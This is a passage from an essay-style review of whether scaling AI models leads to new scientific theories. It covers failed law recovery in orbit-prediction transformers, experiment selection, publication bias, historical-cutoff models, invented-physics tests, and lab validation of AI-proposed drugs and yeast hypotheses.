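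Another test examined the effect of information supplied with the question, as retrieved papers are. With every example a monofact, gpt-oss-20b found 13.9% of the formulas when given only the elements and 27.8% when also given the properties and structure. The researchers then added parts of an explanation written by a model that had the answer. The first quarter of the explanation brought no improvement, half of it raised the score to 56.4%, and all of it raised the score to 97.3%. No retrieved paper would reveal the answer this way, but the jumps suggest that the value of extra text depends far more on whether it contains the missing information than on its length. Theorizer searched for papers specifically for the question, and those papers nearly doubled the precision of its novelty-focused laws.

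### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can learn to predict data very well without learning the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. They trained it further on examples of the force on a planet, had it predict more forces, and used an equation-finding program to look for the formula behind its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong, and three did not contain the distance. When the predictions came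 instead from a simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses, the program found Newton's law every time.

One could object that the force on a light planet depends on its mass, which its path doesn't reveal. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training, so only the distance changed between those examples and the ones to predict. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula in that case was wrong too, because it had the force falling exponentially with distance.

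*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the model had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It had to learn the spatial arrangement of the bins from examples, and it learned this imprecisely, which made distances hard to compute.

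More data improved the map, but using fewer bins improved it more. In small experiments with a one-dimensional wave, halving the number of bins helped about as much as using 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, the gains from adding data slowed considerably, and a larger internal representation of each token made little difference.

Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, its internal values encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999). The 100-position model had in effect learned Kepler's description and the two-position model Newton's,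 but the 100-position model made more accurate predictions. This suggests that lower prediction error does not always bring a model closer to the underlying theory.

The repair relied on already knowing Newton's mechanics. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's mechanics requires only the present position and the one before it, and they could find the force inside the model because they knew to look for it. The model itself did not produce an equation. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a similar result, but for Kepler's third law rather than Newton's mechanics. In a model trained on unlabelled simulated orbits, the learned frequencies varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 in Kepler's law.

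Another option is to build some physics into the model. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), researchers can recover the force law from a network that represents bodies and the forces between pairs of them. The review also warns that built-in physics can hide the effect researchers hope to find. A model with Newton's law fixed inside it could have explained Mercury's orbit only by adding something like the nonexistent planet Vulcan.

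Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models of the time: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and ten of 450 force values, without being told that they were forces, and predicted most of the rest poorly. The models' training data certainly included Newton's law, so the missing step was recognising where it applied. Newer models may well do better, since GPT-6 recovered many altered laws in SciLaws-Bench, where it could also choose its own measurements.

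### Two laws that fit the same data

The simulated orbits in these experiments covered many distances, so they contained enough information to identify the law. Some datasets lack that information, however large they are. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example with two laws of attraction towards a fixed centre. In one, the pull weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity's, and in the other it grows in proportion to the distance, like a spring's. In suitable units, both laws give an acceleration of 1 at distance 1.

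An object that circles the centre at distance 1 with speed 1 follows the same path under both laws. A recording of that orbit fits both equally well, even if it lasts a million years and contains no errors. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence does not determine which theory is right. A larger model or a longer chain of thought cannot determine it from the recording either. A system might still prefer one law because it is simpler or resembles known physics, but that preference would not come from the data.

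A different experiment can distinguish the two laws. If someone releases the object from rest at distance 2, it initially accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, its distance is about 1.98 under the first law and 1.84 under the second, so a single exact measurement would show which of the two holds.

If the instruments are noisy, the experimenter may need to repeat the experiment. Suppose a typical error is 0.1, and the experimenter picks the law whose prediction is closer to the average reading.

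| Number of readings | Chance of picking the wrong law: circular orbit | Chance of picking the wrong law: release, read at time 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.5% |

The timing of readings matters even more than their number. By time 1, the two predictions have moved apart to 1.87 and 1.08, and choosing between the laws from a single reading gives the wrong one less than once in 10,000 times. One reading at a good time is more useful than ten at a poor one, and any reading of the release is more useful than any number of readings of the circular orbit.

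This example has only two candidate laws. Yuan and Liu also work out the returns when a researcher knows almost nothing about the law except that the motion it produces changes gradually with position and velocity. The squared error then falls as B^(−2/(d+4)), where B is the experimental budget and d is the number of quantities that describe the situation. For an object moving in a plane, d is 4 (two for position and two for velocity), so the exponent is −1/4 and halving the squared error takes 16 times the budget, even with the best possible choice of experiments. If the researcher already knows the formula, or guesses it correctly, and has only a few constants to estimate, twice the measurements are usually enough.

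### Which experiments to buy

In SLDBench v2, agents predict the results of large experiments from those of smaller ones. They did far worse when they had to buy the smaller experiments' results than when they received them all. Meng and colleagues also tested four simple rules for choosing what to buy without seeing any results first. They fitted the same kind of power law to the results bought under each rule, so only the data differed. Some problems divide the experiments into groups, such as different model designs. The table gives the median R² on the hidden larger experiments.

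| Share of the full cost spent | Cheapest first | Cheapest in every group | Random | Cheap and expensive in every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.81 | −1.46 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

More data improved the score under every rule, but the worst rule needed half the full budget to reach 0.14, while random choice reached 0.15 with a fifth of it. The worst rule buys the cheapest experiments in every group. These are small, and small experiments alone give little information about how the curve continues. The fourth rule visits the groups in the same order but mixes expensive experiments with cheap ones. At 2% of the full budget, that change raised the score from −1.46 to about zero.

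The agents' results show the same pattern less clearly. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3 both spent a median of about 18% of the full cost, but their median scores were 0.24 and 0.56. Claude Opus 5.5 spent only 4% and had the highest median score of the eight agents, 0.57. In one run on a language-model problem, another agent bought 51 results but none for two of the combinations of settings in the test, and it scored −83.

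The amount of data still mattered. When agents had to buy their data, complete failures generally rose more for those that spent less (a rank correlation of −0.83 across the eight agents). Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and the size of the correlation is uncertain with so few agents.

A program can also choose experiments by calculating what each is likely to reveal. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, SL². It fits a given type of equation to the results so far and keeps several versions that fit well but disagree about the large experiments it has to predict. For each experiment it could run next, it estimates how much the result would reduce its uncertainty about those predictions, and weighs this against the experiment's cost. Across 65 test cases, its predictions were often nearly as good as those from the full data, at about 10% of the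 cost. Li and colleagues supplied the type of equation, whereas the agents in SLDBench v2 had to find one themselves. If the right equation isn't among the candidates, such a program may choose the experiments that best distinguish between wrong ones.

### What the published record leaves out

The agents in SLDBench v2 can only get results from experiments that someone ran and made public. Training text and retrieved papers are limited in the same way, and adding more of them does not correct their bias towards positive results. Suppose a method for making a material works in 20% of all attempts, but in 200 of the 280 published ones, or 71%. Ten times as many papers with the same bias would narrow the statistical uncertainty in the published rate from about three percentage points to one, but the rate would still be 71%, so a system relying on it would become more certain of a wrong answer.

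Missing failures can also make it impossible to distinguish two theories from the published data. Imagine that every published recipe for a ceramic used a furnace between 600 and 700 °C. "It forms above 600 °C" and "it forms only between 600 and 700 °C" fit these papers equally well. If a laboratory has an unpublished failure at 750 °C, that result would refute the first theory without a new experiment, provided the rest of the recipe was sound. Bisht and colleagues' point about failed battery recipes is a real example of this problem.

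Selective publication also violates an assumption of the theory of monofacts, that training data contain no false statements. Suppose twenty teams look for an effect that does not exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one team seems to find the effect and publishes it, and the other nineteen publish nothing. The literature then contains a false monofact and nothing to contradict it. This may be rare in a curated database of materials, but in fields where single studies are often wrong, a model that learns from monofacts could extend an error as easily as a discovery, because nobody has publicly confirmed them.

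Models trained on more papers would still propose few null hypotheses if the added papers had been selected for publication in the same way as the existing ones. Laboratories could help more by releasing their notebooks, and automated laboratories could record every run, including failures, at almost no extra cost. These records would need enough detail to show whether the idea was wrong or the equipment failed. New measurements would fill the same gaps, but they usually cost far more than releasing old ones.

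## Can scaling produce a theory that departs from the training data?

Some theories contradicted nearly everything that experts had written about their subject. Until 1905, for instance, physicists assumed in their textbooks that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Then Albert Einstein proposed that moving clocks run slow. Sceptics doubt that a model trained to continue existing text would ever make such a proposal, however large the model or its training text.

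Thomas Wolf (2025), in *The Einstein AI model*, bases this objection partly on his own career. Wolf, who co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, got straight As because he could predict what his examiners wanted, but as a doctoral student he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks current models have the same weakness. They do "manifold filling", meaning they fill the gaps between things people already know, whereas Copernicus put the Sun at the centre against the accepted astronomy of his time. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that great discoveries and works of art are seldom the likeliest ones. Wolf adds that exam-style tests can't reveal the weakness, because somebody already knows the answers. He expected AI to find elegant proofs and did not count those as revolutions, so recent AI results in mathematics do not answer his objection.

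Copernicus is a less clear-cut example than Wolf suggests, because he cited ancient writers who had already proposed that the Earth moves. The idea was in his "training data" as a minority view. Suppose one passage in 1,000 on the subject supported it. A model that predicted those books perfectly would produce that view about once in 1,000 attempts, so better prediction would not raise the rate above that. Repeated attempts would still produce the idea, but someone would have to pick it out from 999 conventional answers, and a judge model trained on the same books would probably reject it.

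### Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack one of the three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. Induction generalises a rule from many cases. *Abduction* proposes a cause, or a new rule, that would explain a surprising result. Zahavy accepts that AI can do the first two, and uses general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravitation, as evidence that it cannot do the third.

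The available data gave almost no reason to look for a new theory of gravity. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration is proportional to the pull of gravity on it, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was Mercury, whose orbit turns 43 arcseconds further per century than Newton's theory predicts, or about one part in 12 million of a full circle per orbit. A system trained to reduce its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, and the simplest fix was to assume an extra planet, as astronomers did.

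In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would seem to fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same phenomenon, an idea physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this idea by imagining physical sensations, which a system trained on text doesn't have, and proposes giving AI systems a simulated world to act in.

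Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity if given the equivalence principle and Einstein's other assumptions. It might even have been quicker than Einstein. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations, but dropped them because they mistakenly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Correcting the mistake took two years. Zahavy also concedes that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism.

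This last concession weakens the argument from missing data. A contradiction between two theories is also an error signal, and developers could reward a model for removing it. Zahavy also says that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which give only two to five examples of a hidden rule, already test the ability to get from sparse evidence to an explanation. On ARC-AGI-3, a later version made of games, leading models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% by November. One historical case can't establish the remaining claim, that new physics requires simulated sensation. Einstein reported that words played little part in his thinking, but the fact he needed, that all bodies fall at the same rate, had been in print since Galileo, and there may be other ways to get from it to the same principle.

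### Does "not in the data" mean "cannot be generated"?

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, draw the stronger conclusion that beyond a certain boundary, neither a larger model nor more training data will help. A task lies beyond this "novelty horizon" if it meets any one of three conditions.

- It requires an output outside the *convex hull* of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples.
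- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data do not encode.
- It concerns events, theories or measurements from after the training data end.

A small example shows the problem with the first condition. Suppose the training data contain only red squares and blue circles. We can represent each as a point whose first coordinate is colour (0 for red, 1 for blue) and whose second is shape (0 for square, 1 for circle). The examples are then (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their weighted averages form the straight line between them. A red circle is (0, 1), which is not on that line, so the definition puts it out of reach. Yet any model that represents colour and shape separately can combine red with a circle.

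Sentences combine in the same way. "A clock in the cellar runs slower than a clock in the attic" contains only words and grammar that were common in 1850, and it states a consequence of general relativity. The hull also excludes far too much. Kimuya and colleagues say that a model's internal representations have 512 or more dimensions. If examples were spread evenly through a 512-dimensional ball, it would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ of them before a new one was likely to fall inside their hull. Real text is much less spread out than that, but the horizon would probably still exclude many ordinary new sentences, which models write easily.

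"Cannot" isn't literally true either. A language model gives some probability to every token at every step, so it can produce any sentence unless its settings cut off unlikely tokens. Kimuya and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a task is beyond the horizon if the model "cannot reliably perform" it. This makes failure part of the definition, so they still need evidence that each condition leads to failure. The third condition often doesn't lead to failure. An eclipse in 2040 will happen after any present model's training data end, but a model can calculate its date with the same equations that astronomers use.

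Their experiment concerned data, not theories. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write programs to generate readings from a short circuit containing diodes. In the real circuit, the measured voltage and current typically departed from Ohm's law by 0.006 ohms, because each instrument has its own noise. One program calculated one reading from the other, which left a discrepancy of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. Describing the full procedure to the model did not help, and the readings then fell in the wrong voltage range.

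This is a good reason not to treat generated readings as measurements. But a physicist who had never run the circuit could not supply its noise either, and might still propose a correct theory of the circuit. The experiment also provides no evidence about the effect of scale, because it tested only one class of model. Many of today's agents can already run simulators, and Kimuya and colleagues allow that a language model connected to a physical simulator could cross the horizon, though they would no longer call it a pure language model.

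*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes four kinds of conceptual change that are simple enough to write as a program. One infers a hidden quantity from an imbalance between what goes into a process and what comes out, much as Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 when energy seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. In a constructed example, the program estimated a hidden charge of 1.192 per event, against a true value of 1.200.

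Another of the programs replaces the quantities that describe a system with a smaller set and checks whether the new set predicts its own future. The researchers tested this check with a description that turns every state into zero. The description passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems because a constant zero is perfectly predictable, but a theory built on it would be untestable, since it would rule out no possible observation. A second check, on whether the description preserved chosen observable quantities, rejected it every time. People selected the four operations and most of the test systems were simple, so this work is far from inventing a theory like relativity. It does suggest that producing a new description can be much easier than recognising a worthwhile one.

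### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the full range of human abilities.

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to estimate how far the Sun bends starlight. The model would have that principle in its training data, so it would not have to make the jump itself. If it then found the equations of general relativity, it would have done what Zahavy already concedes a model might do. To test his claim, the training data would have to end before the 1907 article.

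Examiners could also score whether a model found a new theory separately from whether that theory was right. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory that also reconciled gravity with special relativity, but it implied that light does not bend. A model that reached Nordström's theory would have departed from its training data and produced something testable, even though observations of the 1919 eclipse contradicted it. Einstein's final theory predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice his 1911 figure. To score the two separately, examiners could ask the model how much light bends, as well as for its equations.

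A prompt can give the model a lot of information through its choice of which results to mention. Suppose that 10,000 experimental results were available at the cutoff, and the prompt asks the model to explain three that later proved decisive. There are about 170 billion ways to choose three results from 10,000, so the choice alone may supply up to 37 bits of information. By the measure described earlier for expert hints, that could replace 170 billion blind attempts. The real figure is lower because some of the three would already have looked puzzling at the time. Even so, a fair test would leave the model to find the problem itself.

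### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla has trained models that could be used for a test of this kind. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers published before 1905. The text covers Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. A companion model of the same size, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, was trained further on pre-1900 physics texts. It is an intermediate stage in a series that ends with reinforcement learning for discovery. Hla built it on a separate base model because the standard one's training data included some text from after 1900.

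Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Relativity was well known by then, so they suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. So far they have tested only programming. They showed a series of models a few functions in Python, a modern programming language, and gave each model 100 attempts at every new problem.

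The model's success rate at writing Python programs rose slowly but steadily with training compute. All the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples in the prompt. In one case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The prompt supplied nearly everything, but no text from 1930 contains Python, so the rising success rate is direct but modest evidence that scale helps a model go beyond its training text.

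Some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War leaked into the 13-billion-parameter model despite a filter. Such facts can enter through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Later knowledge could also leak in when developers train the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers during this training, and an earlier version of the model ended up writing in listicles. If a modern judge can pass on a style, it might also favour answers that sound relativistic, because its training covered relativity.

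Conventional scanning software makes so many errors that models learn from its output only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raise this to 70%. Newer AI-based scanners are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, used Copernicus as a test case. He trained a 110-million-parameter model first on 2,851 general documents, from which he had removed the astronomy he could find, and then on astronomical works from before Copernicus. The model mentioned a moving Earth in 5.7% of its 1,680 continuations of unfinished sentences, but none of these mentions developed into a theory. A judge model rated about 94% of the outputs as only partly coherent.

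The figure had been higher, at 8.3%, before the model was trained on any ancient astronomy, so that training can't be what first produced the idea. The mentions could come from chance combinations of words or from traces of modern astronomy in the general documents, some of which were fairly recent. Ptolemy's *Almagest*, one of the astronomical works, also argues against a rotating Earth, so unless the filter removed that passage, the idea was in the training data, presented as an error.

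De Bernardis also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that had certainly seen modern astronomy. Before any further training, it put the Earth at the centre in 13% of its continuations of archaically worded astronomy prompts. If archaic wording can bring out an old theory, modern wording in a historical test could bring out traces of a newer theory that leaked into the training data.

All of these models are small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Levine and colleagues' model took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, a five-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Levine and colleagues expect to collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. At their present ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters and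 take 3 × 10²³ operations, about 1/300 of 10²⁶. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have less text to train on. It would also need many papers in German, and their collection is almost entirely in English.

### Invented physics

Tests with invented laws avoid the shortage of text, because researchers can give them to the largest models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests models on observations from invented worlds with unfamiliar physics. In the first world, force determines speed instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces Newton's F = ma. The model reads 12 everyday observations, such as a block moving at full speed the instant a steady pull begins. It then proposes rules, makes them precise, predicts what will happen in new situations and reviews its work. It is not allowed to use words such as "mass" or "acceleration",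 even to say that they don't apply.

Each of three models had five trials. Two judge models checked whether the rules and predictions were right, and whether the rules formed an organised set without repetition. A person settled disputed cases if the judges disagreed too often.

| Model | Right rules and predictions | Well-organised rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
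| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to F = ma in four of its five trials, as Wolf would expect. GPT-5.5 never did. It rejected F = ma every time the observations contradicted it, even though the equation must be among the most frequently repeated in its training text. This counts against the view that language models cannot contradict their training text. It is weaker evidence about scientific revolutions, because the 12 observations pointed clearly to the new rule, whereas Einstein had no comparable set. The new rule also resembles Aristotle's account of motion, so it is not entirely foreign to the training text.

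The second world followed Aristotle's mechanics, and the models again passed 6 of 15 trials. In the third, where every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second, they passed none. They almost always predicted the right direction of change but often the wrong amount, because they reverted to ordinary formulas. To take a hypothetical example, if the height a thrown ball reaches falls by 1% in that world, a model that instead reduces the launch speed by 1% and applies the usual formula will predict a fall of about 2%.

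The models also usually missed such mistakes when reviewing their work. In every world, at least two thirds of the trials with an earlier error ended with a review that reported none. A single wrong prediction failed a trial, so the pass rates understate how much the models got right. But a theory that departs from familiar physics has to stay consistent through many calculations, and a model that keeps reverting to the old formulas will not correctly calculate what its new theory predicts.

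Researchers can also disguise real discoveries, as *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) does by restating well-known ones as puzzles without the vocabulary of their field. If a model solves the original problem but not the disguised one, it probably solved the original from memory. But the disguise can remove information the solver needs, and the puzzle's writer, who knows the answer, may hint at it. Giving the same puzzles to scientists who don't know the discovery would help show whether a model failed because it reasoned badly or because the puzzle was badly written.

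### What failures and successes would show

When a small historical model fails, the cause could be its size, its text or its later training. Levine and colleagues have built a control, a "modern twin" with the same design and training compute that learned from web text. That text covers relativity, so the twin can't be given the Einstein test, but Zhang's third world is new to both models. Their size would be a likely cause if both failed there, and the historical model's text would be a more likely one if only that model failed. Researchers should also test whether a historical model can derive something its text does contain, such as Kepler's third law from Newton's law of gravitation. If it can't, it is too weak for its failure on relativity to be evidence about its ability to form new concepts.

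If a model fails in 1,000 independent attempts, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it isn't necessarily zero and could be one in 10,000. A larger model might succeed more often, and a reliable test could pick out the rare good answer.

Supporters of scaling reply to the sceptics that new theories are made of old parts. General relativity combined Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, field equations in the style of Maxwell's, and the long-known fact that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. On this view, larger models should find more distant combinations and work out their consequences more accurately. Reinforcement learning could also help, because it rewards success rather than resemblance to the training text. The programming results support the argument about recombination, though only on a very small scale. The argument about reinforcement learning depends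 on having a way to score new theories that doesn't simply measure agreement with existing textbooks.

A single uncontaminated success by a model trained only on text would refute the claim that such models cannot produce a theory that departs from their training data. To show that scale is responsible, researchers would need to test models of increasing size, all with the same training cutoff, on many historical episodes, using prompts that do not point to the answer. Some episodes should be ones where the accepted theory was right, as Newton's theory of gravity was about the orbit of Uranus, so that a model that always rejects the accepted theory scores badly. If the rate of correct departures rose with model size, that would be strong evidence that scaling helps.

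The sceptics would have strong evidence if, over say a thousandfold increase in compute, larger models got steadily better at deriving consequences from given assumptions but did not propose the right new assumptions any more often. If models trained in a simulated physical world then succeeded where text-only models with the same compute had failed, that would support Zahavy's explanation in particular.

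Present-day models can be given a version of the test that uses no historical text. They would have to propose a concept absent from today's literature and derive from it a prediction that current theories contradict. The answer could not have leaked into the training data, and developers could train on as much text as they like. But someone would have to run the experiment to check the prediction.

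## Does the cost of experiments limit the gains?

A program that writes hypotheses faster will speed up science only if someone can test them. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes, while a test on living cells takes days and a trial in patients takes years. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) connects this difference to AI's recent record. In mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, programs that generate and score many candidates have made progress on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only a partial answer.

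### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

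About 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms or earlier results. For those papers, humans need to check only the formal statement.

Finding a proof can be cheap too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) puts the token cost of finding ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. The model later wrote a Lean proof for each. At such prices, a failure rate of 91% matters little. If each of the 4,000 problems in the October release had required a $5,000 laboratory experiment, the tests would have cost $20 million, or about $54,000 per success.

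But a proof shows only that a statement follows from certain axioms. No observation can count against that, so a proof is not an empirical theory. Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in flat space. A proof checker could confirm every line of his argument, but that wouldn't help determine whether the space around the Sun is flat. General relativity implies that it isn't quite flat.

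The comparison does carry over to the mathematical part of a theory. Scientists have to derive predictions before they can test them. A model that checks derivations might have caught within a day the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years, but astronomers would still have had to wait for an eclipse to measure the bending of starlight. OpenAI's results are therefore good evidence of what more computation can achieve when checking takes very few resources, but weak evidence of how many empirical theories the same computation would confirm.

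### Co-Scientist's drugs for leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs, and asked which drugs might have a new use. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists read the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for laboratory testing. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish.

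The most potent drug was binimetinib, which is used to treat skin cancer. In three of the four leukaemia cell lines, a concentration as low as 2 nanomolar halved growth. Yet in an earlier clinical trial, binimetinib alone had done little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but a test on cells can't show whether that would work.

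In a second round, the system had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from its ranked list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of the most sensitive leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of non-cancerous control cells took 180 nanomolar. But two of the other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, and doses that high would cut the control cells' growth by more than half.

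Gottweis and colleagues also tested seven combinations of two or three drugs for synergy in two leukaemia cell lines. Drugs are synergistic when they achieve more together than their separate effects would predict. Five combinations were synergistic in the first line and three in the second, but only two in both.

Four of the eight single drugs failed, although a figure caption in the study describes all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses as verified. Half is still a high success rate if most drugs have no effect on these cells. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many drugs would have worked if the oncologists had chosen eight without Co-Scientist. The oncologists also deserve some credit because they picked which candidates to test.

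### Liver scarring and gene transfer

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison between drug targets suggested by Co-Scientist and targets chosen by a researcher. The team asked Co-Scientist how changes in the packaging and chemical marking of DNA might contribute to liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein that control these changes. One of the researchers chose two other targets after reading the literature.

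The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They added each drug together with a protein that causes scarring, and measured a fluorescent label in the cells that make collagen, the main material of scars. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the tissue, while the drugs against the scientist's two targets did not reduce scarring. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

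Two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeded and neither of the other two did, but five tests are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better targets. If the source of a target made no difference, both successes would still fall among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Each test also required about three weeks to grow and treat the organoids, which the researchers had spent years developing.

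Gottweis and colleagues' third case required no new experiment. A group of microbiologists had already worked out how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among many species of bacteria. These pieces travel in a virus-like shell, and they can enter more species by attaching the shell to tails from different viruses. Before publishing this, the group asked Co-Scientist to explain how the DNA spreads, and after two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

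The match shows that the system can reach a hypothesis that experiments support. Without those experiments, however, its answer would have been another untested proposal, so the match doesn't show that science would have advanced two days after someone asked the question. The microbiologists had also chosen a question they knew had an interesting answer.

### A robot laboratory for yeast

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a system that automates much more of the testing. It connects a hypothesis generator to the robot scientist Eve (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*). A program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and related them to the amounts of amino acids in 4,678 strains, each lacking one gene. It found, for example, that caffeine-resistant strains tend to contain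 less of the amino acid arginine. Adding arginine should therefore make yeast more sensitive to caffeine.

The search produced 1,933 hypotheses of this kind, none of them written by a language model. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, designed the experiments and turned the plans into instructions for machines. The robots grew yeast for 20 hours with a harmful substance, an added nutrient, or both. They also ran a control with a different amino acid to check whether any effect was specific to the nutrient in the hypothesis.

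Brunnsåker and colleagues evaluated nine hypotheses, and three correctly predicted a specific effect. Arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast, glutamate made spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid. The system proposed the aminoadipate hypothesis after analysing data from an earlier test in which its prediction had failed.

Even these three successes were incomplete. Each hypothesis also implied that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells, but only arginine clearly did. Glutamate probably acts through another substance that the cells make from it. Aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic, so the apparent protection could arise partly because yeast that barely grows with one of them can't slow down much more when the other is added.

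People prepared the stock solutions, carried some plates and files between machines, and reviewed every experiment for safety. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) quotes King, the senior author, as saying that human scientists "remain essential for defining research priorities".

The table shows how many proposals remained at each stage. "Confirmed" means that the drug or nutrient had the predicted effect in the laboratory.

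| | Candidates | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, first round | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs, second round | – | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Yeast, hypotheses from the search | 1,933 | 8 | 2 |
| Yeast, follow-up hypothesis | 1 | 1 | 1 |

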